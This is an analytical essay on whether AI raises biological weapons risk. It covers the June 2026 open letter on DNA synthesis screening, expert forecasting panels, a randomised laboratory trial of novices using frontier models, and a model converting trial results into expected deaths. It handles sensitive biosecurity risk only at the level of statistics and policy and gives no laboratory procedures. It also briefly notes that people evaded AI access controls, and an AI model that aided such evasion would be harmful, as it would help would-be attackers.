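On 3 June 2026, researchers, former officials and the heads of several AI companies published an open letter to US legislators. In a newsletter, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) counted 69 AI and national security leaders among the signatories. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories want Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records.

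GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes the evidence on present threats as "genuinely mixed" and states that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Kent advised intelligence analysts never to attach an adjective to "possible", and this phrase shows why. "Real possibility" sounds far more likely than the National Academies' "theoretically possible", but neither phrase gives the odds the writers had in mind. The two phrases also describe different events, and a 90% chance that knowledge barriers erode would not be a 90% chance of an attack.

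The vagueness barely weakens the letter's own argument. The signatories say that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments have for decades recognised the need for it. They also call screening one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures available. But other people can quote the phrase without that context. Three weeks later, a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) to the White House science office quoted the "real possibility" clause in its opening lines.

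In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guerra (2026) argues for putting several layers of defence in place before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". Acting before there is proof makes sense, since the proof might be an attack. But the same reasoning applies to every undemonstrated danger, and governments can't prepare equally for all of them. To rank them, governments need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. Guerra's headline also includes the forecast that "we still have a window", with no date for when it will close.

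*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey from the same month in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The 70% is the share of experts who agreed with a statement that put no number on the risk, though readers could easily mistake it for the probability of an attack. The experts who agreed could all believe that the yearly chance of an attack had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000.

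Bettelheim and Owens also describe five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic wrote that it took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to worrying states routinely evade its access controls, not as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats" due to Claude. The cases show that *N* may not be zero, but like Anthropic's hacking cases, they don't give a rate.

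### The case that laboratory work remains the obstacle

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people have made similar warnings about each new biotechnology since the 1980s. In her account, the main obstacles were always practical skill, adapting methods to local conditions, and fitting many stages of work together, not access to technology or written instructions.

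The Soviet anthrax programme is one of the main examples. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received samples and extensive protocols from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but took five years to produce it. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from Russia came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three years of further experiments.

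Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that an expert could write down. Some of it is unconscious, and some belongs to a team, so no single member has all of it. A novice may also be unable to recognise mistakes in a model's advice. Brent and McKelvey's argument works best for skills that people can put into words but usually don't. If the important skills are unconscious or shared, even a complete set of written instructions would leave them out.

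The Soviet example, like that of Breivik's bomb, is one difficult project and can't show how often such projects fail. Stepnogorsk was also a state factory whose staff couldn't ask an AI model for help, and a small group with a smaller aim may not face the same problems. The International AI Safety Report notes that models can now troubleshoot by video and audio, and can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. That might replace part of what the visiting scientists provided, though probably not what they couldn't have put into words.

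The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), agrees that physical laboratory work "will remain necessary for the foreseeable future", but leaves open the central question of how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time.

Neither sceptic gives a probability. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that current assessments exaggerate the threat, but to show that an estimate is too high, a critic needs both the estimate and a better one. The claim that AI "increases risk" would be true even if AI had raised the chance of an attack by only a hundredth, which a sceptic could accept. As long as neither side gives numbers, it is hard to tell how much they disagree.

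Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* states the disagreement in a form that could be quantified. AI makes a significant difference if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, but a more limited one if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

Suppose AI makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed in the first case and 1.2 times as likely in the second. Someone who is 80% sure that information is the hard part should expect an average uplift of

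(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 1.2) = 8.24.

A sceptic who is 80% sure that physical skill is the hard part should expect

(0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 1.2) = 2.96.

Their estimates differ by less than a factor of three, although one would write that AI greatly increases the risk and the other that people exaggerate it. Two thirds of the sceptic's figure comes from the case the sceptic considers unlikely. To reach an average uplift of 1.5, the sceptic would have to be about 97% sure that physical skill is the hard part, and a few historical examples can hardly justify that much confidence. The uplifts of 10 and 1.2 are invented, but researchers can measure such effects by comparing the laboratory work of novices with and without access to a model, as a randomised trial has done.

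## The 2025 expert panel on language models and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve predictions, asked 68 people for probabilities, which neither side of the tacit-knowledge dispute had given. Forty-six were experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 were superforecasters. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025. Each estimated the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached particular levels of ability. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the full study, reports the main results. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance with no condition attached, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

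By April 2025 a model had met that condition. In July, TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict".

### What the panel forecast

The event was a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Parry, Williams and colleagues write in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, an account of a later survey by the same institute, that "human-caused" includes accidents such as laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases. An epidemic would count even if nobody had used AI to cause it, so TIME's phrase "the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic" is narrower than what the panel forecast.

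The fivefold increase is hard to interpret because the forecasts include accidental epidemics as well as deliberate ones. If a forecaster attributes 0.2 of the initial 0.3 percentage points to accidents and thinks chatbots hardly affect those, a rise to 1.5% means that the chance of a deliberate epidemic goes from 0.1% to 1.3%, a thirteenfold increase. Accidents also complicate the starting figure. Someone convinced that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory would count one such epidemic in the past 50 years, a crude rate of 2% a year, which is already above 1.5%. A forecaster's opinion about COVID-19's origin could change their estimate more than any opinion about AI.

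The table gives the median expert's forecasts. The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000, the smallest death toll that counts.

| Condition | Chance in 2028 | Roughly one year in | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 333 | 300 |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 67 | 1,500 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 | 1,250 |
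| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 | 400 |

The true expected deaths could be far higher, since 100,000 deaths is only the minimum for an epidemic to count. Righetti's central figure for an epidemic started by one person or a very small group is 2.5 million deaths. If such epidemics killed that many people on average, expected deaths would be 7,500 a year at 0.3% and 37,500 at 1.5%.

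In the terms used here, the 0.3% is an absolute probability. It is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it already accounts for whatever they expected AI to be able to do by then. The institute calls it a "baseline", but it isn't the risk in a world without capable AI.

The institute asked about thirteen capabilities, and several raised the median by about as much as the virology test did. The median was 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make live influenza virus, and 1.5% if a model did well on a troubleshooting test. It is odd that the first figure was lower, because in that case a huge number of people would have a skill that few now have, while a model that does well on the test might or might not give people that skill.

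One possible explanation is that influenza virus made in a laboratory need not be a strain that could cause an epidemic, while a model as good as the best virologists might help skilled attackers with more dangerous pathogens. The difference is also small for a panel of 46. But the experts may simply have found each scenario alarming and raised their forecasts by a similar amount each time. In that case, their answers show that they thought AI capabilities would matter, but give little evidence about which capabilities matter most.

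### What a median leaves out

The median is the middle answer in a group, with half the answers at or below it and half at or above it, however far away they are. Suppose five forecasters give 0.001%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, and it would still be 0.3% if the last forecaster had said 90%. The mean is about 2.3%, more than seven times the median, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the last forecaster's answer. The geometric mean, which averages the answers by their order of magnitude, is 0.17%.

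None of the three is the single correct summary. Someone who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a 20% chance that the true risk is 10% adds two percentage points to the overall risk. Someone who suspects that the 10% forecast was careless will prefer the median, because one careless forecast barely changes it. The choice matters a great deal for a danger of this kind, since most of the expected deaths may come from the possibility that the most worried forecasters are right.

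The institute's summary reports medians but not the mean or the range of individual answers, which can be wide. Parry and colleagues report that in the institute's later survey of 77 people, the median for a similar event was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The mean in that survey was therefore at least about 0.33%. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the mean would be at least 1.3%.

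The institute's chart includes a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts. It would narrow if the institute surveyed 4,600 experts instead of 46, even if they disagreed just as much, so it isn't the range in which the true risk probably lies.

Comparing two medians can also mislead. Imagine three experts:

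- one goes from 0.1% to 1.5% when told to assume the capability
- one stays at 0.3%
- one stays at 2%

The group's median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, although two of the three think the capability makes no difference. The real panel probably didn't split like this, but the medians alone can't show that the typical expert expected a fivefold increase. To show that, the institute would have to calculate each expert's own ratio and report the median ratio.

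### The virology troubleshooting test

The condition that attracted the most attention concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Troubleshooting matters because AI safety experts have long thought that terrorist groups would get stuck at this step. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the forecasting study who works at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told TIME that with AI, the expertise to cause a pandemic on purpose "could become accessible to many, many more people".

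The institute's condition was that AI match the best score among five teams of virologists on the test. That score was higher than the 22% that expert virologists averaged.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. They did not know that Donoughe was already testing models on the same questions. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the team. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

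Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests and also found that o3 did very well. On the text-only questions from the virology test, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. The best score on those questions more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

That comparison covers only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent model, counts 279 questions in the full version, of which 172 require interpreting an image, leaving 107 for a text-only comparison. Reading a photograph of a failed experiment may be closer to what a novice needs help with than answering a question in which an expert has already described the problem in words. The report describes the test as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological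 misuse capability".

### Why 1.5% did not become the current estimate

The experts' 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI passing the test. Even if AI has passed it, 1.5% becomes their new estimate only if they learn that it has and learn nothing else that matters. TIME came close to treating 1.5% as their new estimate when it wrote that human-caused pandemics "could" be five times more likely than a year earlier.

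The experts' two figures do show how surprising they would have found the result. With 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition holds, the chance of the condition can't exceed 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%, because at 20% those cases already account for the whole 0.3%. If the forecaster thought the condition had a 10% chance, the risk without it would have to be about 0.17%:

(0.1 × 1.5%) + (0.9 × 0.17%) ≈ 0.3%.

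Medians for a group needn't obey this rule exactly, but they fit the panel's belief that models would not pass the test for years.

A surprise this large has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications. AI may have advanced faster than the experts expected, in which case models in 2028 will be stronger than they assumed and even 1.5% may be too low. Or the test may be easier for a language model than it looked, in which case passing it indicates less practical help than the experts thought.

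Suppose an expert thought it equally likely that a model which passed would be a real help in the laboratory, making the risk 2.5%, or would merely be good at tests, leaving it at 0.5%. The average is 1.5%. If the expert then saw evidence that reduced the first possibility to one in five, the estimate would fall to

(0.2 × 2.5%) + (0.8 × 0.5%) = 0.9%,

although the condition was still true.

The caption to the main chart in a post about the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, specifies a test performed in the first quarter of 2026. The actual result came almost a year earlier, in April 2025, so attackers had more time to use such models before 2028, and developers and governments had more time to respond. For example, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and models much stronger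 than o3 have appeared since. An expert who updated a forecast on the virology result alone would miss both developments.

The institute's later survey gives some evidence of what forecasters do in practice. The institute began work on it in August 2025, months after o3's result. The median forecast was 0.3%, on a slightly broader question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. If forecasters had multiplied the risk by five because of the virology result, that median should have been nearer 1.5%. The survey had a different mix of participants, so it can't show that any one person failed to update their forecast. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again, which would be a much better check.

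The original 0.3% is also out of date. Most of the panelists thought this capability was more than five years away, and their own answers imply that they should have given a higher figure had they known the truth. Unless they now think less of the test, their estimate should be above 0.3%, but their survey answers aren't enough to determine how far above.

### Forecasts with safeguards in place

The institute asked participants to forecast how two kinds of precaution would change the risk if AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and if it had enabled 50% to do so.

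One precaution would require developers to keep the most advanced models proprietary, with closed weights, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who can download them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so protection against jailbreaks is of little use unless the weights stay closed.

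The other precaution was a legal requirement, in all major economies, to screen DNA orders and customers. The signatories of the June 2026 letter want Congress to require the same screening. Screening could stop an attacker who has excellent instructions but still needs the material.

With both precautions, the median expert's forecast for the 50% version fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The assumed capability had raised the forecast by 0.95 percentage points, and the precautions lowered it by 0.85 points, reversing about 90% of the increase. The two precautions together also brought the forecast for the 10% version close to the baseline.

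The 0.4% figure is for both precautions together and doesn't show what either would achieve alone. If they were equally effective and worked independently, each would remove about two thirds of the added risk and leave the total near 0.6%. If an attacker could easily get around one of them, the other would account for nearly all of the reduction. A government that can pass a screening law but can't stop foreign developers from publishing weights needs the separate figures, and shouldn't assume that screening alone will lower the risk to 0.4%.

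A return to nearly 0.3% is good news about the total risk, but a reader can't use it to work out how much of AI's contribution remains, because DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If screening cut the risk without the new capability from 0.3% to 0.2%, a total of 0.4% would mean that AI was still doubling the risk.

No company can put either precaution in place alone. The first would fail if a single developer published the weights of an equally capable model. The second is DNA screening, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes as a major gap. American rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private company that makes DNA. The panel's 0.4% is the risk if the United States adopted a policy it has not adopted and if half of all non-experts had the capability, so it isn't a forecast of the risk under today's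 safeguards.

### Who took part, and how much to trust them

The institute looked for experts among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium of engineering biologists, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. More than three quarters had a doctorate. The superforecasters qualified by doing well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

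Only 3% of the roughly 1,500 invited experts finished the survey, which the institute had warned would take 5 to 15 hours. Experts willing to spend that long forecasting epidemics may well worry about them more than their colleagues do, and those who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity have probably already heard the case for concern. Some busy experts with access to confidential information may have declined for other reasons, so the bias may not all be in one direction. With 97% of the answers missing, nobody can calculate a correction for the bias.

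The institute picked the superforecasters for their accuracy on other subjects, so their answers are a partial check on the experts'. In its summary, the institute describes the superforecasters' results as "similar" to the experts', but gives medians only for the experts. In a 2022 tournament, by contrast, the biorisk experts' median for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was 3%, against 0.8% for superforecasters, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The similar answers in 2025 make it less likely that the experts' professional interest in the subject explains their figures. Both groups could still have made the same error, as they did about how soon AI would pass the virology test.

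That error undermines the unconditional forecast of 0.3%, which depends on what AI will be able to do by 2028. It has less bearing on the 1.5%, because that question told participants to assume the capability. Answering it well required knowing what an attacker could do with such a model, which biologists can judge better than they can predict the pace of AI.

Another worry is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. A participant who has written 0.3% for the risk and must then revise it for thirteen scenarios may think in multiples of 0.3%, whatever the scenario. Participants may also have taken a question about how a capability would change the risk to imply that it would. Either effect could explain the similar increases for very different capabilities. The institute could test for both by giving each scenario to a separate group that had never stated a baseline.

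The most basic problem is that nobody has a record of accuracy on events this rare. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, often with probabilities well above zero. Skill at telling 30% from 50% may not carry over to telling 0.3% from 0.03%. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which specialists put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, and notes that experts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents even when using similar models.

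Observing whether epidemics occur can't settle such disagreements quickly. Fifty years without an epidemic of this kind would be only about 1.8 times as likely if the true risk were 0.3% a year as if it were 1.5%. A single epidemic would favour the 1.5% estimate by five to one, but it could still have happened by chance if the risk were 0.3%.

The researchers concede much of this. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the study's co-authors, said of the 2022 tournament that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Karger said the figures might be too high or too low, but that it was very important to document and compare them. The institute has also said it is working on better methods for forecasting low-probability events.

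The researchers behind the 2025 study argued to TIME that its results as a whole pointed in an ominous direction, even for a reader who doubted the exact numbers. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, concluded that "near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk". This is again a claim about what is possible, even though the survey had produced a percentage for every scenario. It also withstands the objections better than the rest of the result, because a panel can be wrong about the level of a risk and still be right that it is rising.

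The size of the probabilities still matters to anyone deciding what to spend on prevention. The panel's forecasts imply that the two precautions would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. If every probability were ten times too high, the minimum would be 85. Mandatory screening might be worth its cost at either figure, but a ban on publishing the weights of advanced models would also hold back useful research and is much harder to justify at the lower one.

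## The laboratory trial that tested the forecasters

The 2025 panel had to guess how much a model that does well on virology questions would help someone doing laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, measured this directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned access to AI models.

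The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

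Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and an extra one in measuring genetic material.

### Few successes in either group

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The table gives each group's success rate on each task, and the rate with models divided by the rate without.

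| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

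Every interval includes 1, the value that would mean no effect. For the three core tasks together, the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

The clearest sign that models helped was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result is less convincing. People with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who never started a task was counted as failing every step in it.

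After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4.

These results are the closest anyone has come to measuring *U*, the uplift in the formula for expected deaths. In the earlier invented example, with a baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year and no safeguards, an uplift of 1.4 would raise the total to 2,800 and one of 2.62 would raise it to 5,240. Anthropic's planning trial found that Claude Opus 4, one of the models available to these participants, multiplied the scores of written plans by 2.53. As a value for *U*, 2.53 is near the top of the range that the laboratory results allow.

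The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it can rule out a very large one. If the models had raised the success rate on the core tasks from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. The earlier example about tacit knowledge assumed a tenfold uplift for the case where information is the hard part. An uplift that large would have meant about 50 successes among the 77 people instead of four.

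The results also show why an analyst shouldn't simply multiply average success rates along a chain of steps. Multiplying the internet-only group's rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. One reason is that participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Another is probably that people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others.

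### Wrong advice or missing skill

Some readers took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge is a real barrier. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio looked for an answer in the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which is a purely computational problem. By the original count, 56 people with models requested the right pieces and 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so most seemed to have failed in the laboratory work. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41%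 of that group, about twice the original rate.

If perfect advice had given all 60 people who requested materials that 41% chance, about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of those who had only the internet. The uplift for this task would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. Even 1.75 is probably too high, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work.

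Other evidence also suggests that advice from a chat window has limits. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

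The trial doesn't fully support either side of the tacit-knowledge dispute. More than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture, which people usually learn from a mentor, so written and filmed instructions can take a beginner further than sceptics might expect. But because this group had no AI, its success suggests a higher *p*, the chance of success without a model, and provides little evidence about *U*.

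Completing these tasks is also far from carrying out an attack. The work was easier than a real attempt would be because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish, and the virus they made is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. But a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work and use a model at any hour, and might already have scientific training. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

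### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median predictions that Parry and colleagues report.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
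| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. Active Site's researchers had been even further off when they planned the trial. They assumed success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them.

The trial was too small to measure the uplift precisely but large enough to refute the median prediction. If beginners with these models had a 27% chance of success, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes in about one in a million trials. If the chance were 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, this would happen in about one in 280 trials.

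The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, but about two thirds of their error for the trial group with models came from overestimating what beginners can do without AI. They expected models to add only ten percentage points, and the superforecasters expected eight. Perhaps people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it is to learn. However, none of the differences between groups of forecasters that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

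The institute's earlier panel had underestimated how soon models would match a top team on the virology test, but these forecasters overestimated how much such models would help a beginner. The two errors partly cancel out in an estimate of the risk.

### How the estimates of risk moved

The same 77 people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, with the middle half of their answers between 0.005% and 1%. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the ends of that range correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths that year.

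Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A modest change is reasonable because the forecast includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and the trial tested neither. The forecast is also for 2028, when attackers will have much better models than those of mid-2025. The forecasters made a larger cut to their estimates of the chance that novices could build a virus from start to finish, which the trial bears on more directly.

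The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change. Their second answers were closer together, which could mean that the evidence had persuaded people or that those with unusual views had moved towards the group. To separate the two effects, the institute could show some forecasters only the trial result and others only their colleagues' answers.

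The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately still disagreed widely about the larger risk. Their median estimate was 0.18% before they learned the result and 0.10% afterwards. The middle half of their first estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a spread of more than 70-fold.

Even so, readers can see from the numbers that people changed their minds, and by how much. The sentence "AI could help a novice make a virus" was just as defensible after the trial as before it. Four people with models had completed the core tasks, and if none had, someone defending the sentence could have said that the next models might do better. A person who believed it may have become much less worried, but nobody could tell that from the wording. A verbal rating can at least show a change, as Anthropic's did when it went from "very low" to "low", but readers can't tell how large the change was.

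A revised estimate can still be badly wrong. The median forecast fell by a third, but the forecasters had initially disagreed by a factor of 200, and no single trial of beginners will show whether the true figure is nearer 0.005% or 1%.

### Forecasts made before the next trial

The institute also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the internet-only group and 25% of the group with models succeeded, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The first panel gave a slightly higher estimate, 1.5%, for a model that matched virologists on a test, although half of the beginners completing the laboratory work seems a much more alarming result.

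The risk rises by less than the success rate, as it should if beginners with AI account for only part of it. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% have nothing to do with beginners' skill, and the other 0.1 points grow in proportion to their success. A fivefold and a tenfold increase would then give

0.2% + (5 × 0.1%) = 0.7%

0.2% + (10 × 0.1%) = 1.2%.

Both are close to the forecasters' medians. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers fit the view that about a third of the present risk depends on what beginners can do.

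Conditional forecasts like these establish what a trial's result would mean before anyone has a reason to argue about it. If a repeat found a 25% success rate, a developer could not easily dismiss it as irrelevant to the risk, because forecasters had already said such a result would more than double their estimates. A government could also decide in advance which safeguards it would require if that happened. The METR post similarly urges AI companies to work out which results would make safeguards necessary and to build those safeguards before a trial produces such a result.

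After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters gave a median prediction for the group with models of 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find a larger uplift.

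A recent test of AI models working alone is a reason for caution about that prediction. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asked models to design complete cloning experiments. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It failed 14 of the 50 tasks that required a full protocol, even with ten attempts at each. The models rarely lacked basic knowledge, but they left out checks that an experienced biologist would make routinely, and a beginner is unlikely to notice the omission. These results are compatible with Rodriguez and colleagues' findings, because the trial's cloning task was simpler than designing a whole experiment.

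The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. The METR post proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, each with several models, to check whether the faster tests that developers use are still informative.

The size of a repeat trial matters as well as its speed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, researchers would need about 40 people in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 11%, which is roughly what the forecasters expect by 2030, they would need about 600. A repeat as large as the first trial would therefore probably detect the larger rise, which would alarm the forecasters most, but could easily miss the smaller rise they think likely.

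## Models that turn test results into expected deaths

A laboratory trial can show that more beginners are able to make a virus, but not how many people would die as a result. Righetti built the GovAI model to estimate those deaths from trial results. The first condition of its main scenario is that, in a trial that gives science and engineering graduates three months and $100,000, AI raises the share who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The second is that AI also helps people write satisfactory attack plans. If both conditions are met, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the model rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion, a year.

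The models of mid-2025 probably did not meet the first condition. Active Site's trial results make a ten-point rise very unlikely, even though the trial's work was easier than making influenza.

The estimate covers only individuals and groups of up to five who make a virus themselves. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate excludes governments, larger groups, laboratory accidents and anthrax, so the total risk from the same AI system would be higher. But it also assumes no safeguards. If safeguards kept nine in ten would-be attackers from getting the system's help, the extra 12,000 deaths would fall to about 1,200.

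### Where the inputs come from

The table gives Righetti's central figure for each input, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Input | Main sources | People with doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world | 150,000 (40,000 to 400,000) | 20 million (10 to 40 million) |
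| Success in the laboratory | Expert forecasts; error rates in other skilled work | 20% (5% to 50%) | 1% (0.1% to 4%) |
| Success at the practical side of an attack | Records of terrorist plots and other crimes; expert forecasts | 67% (40% to 100%) | 26% (10% to 70%) |
| People who try each year, per million | Terrorism cases; other rare violence; extremist beliefs | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) |
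| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Private expert interviews; a review of virus research | 20% (10% to 40%) | The same |
| Deaths per epidemic | Records of natural epidemics | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | The same |

A third group is about 200 million other people who could afford the equipment. Righetti gives them a 0.1% chance of success in the laboratory and assumes that 0.01 per million try each year.

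The headcounts have the best support. To count people with relevant doctorates, Righetti began with the roughly 2,600 that American universities award each year. He then allowed for older graduates whose skills have faded, removed people who could not afford a home laboratory, and multiplied by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world.

Righetti knew of no published trial of beginners, so he relied on judgement to estimate the chance of laboratory success. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave novices a 0% to 5% chance and highly skilled people 55% to 75%. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for people with doctorates. As a rough check, Righetti also calculated the chances by assuming that people make mistakes in the laboratory as often as they do in other technical work, which gave 0.02% and 13%.

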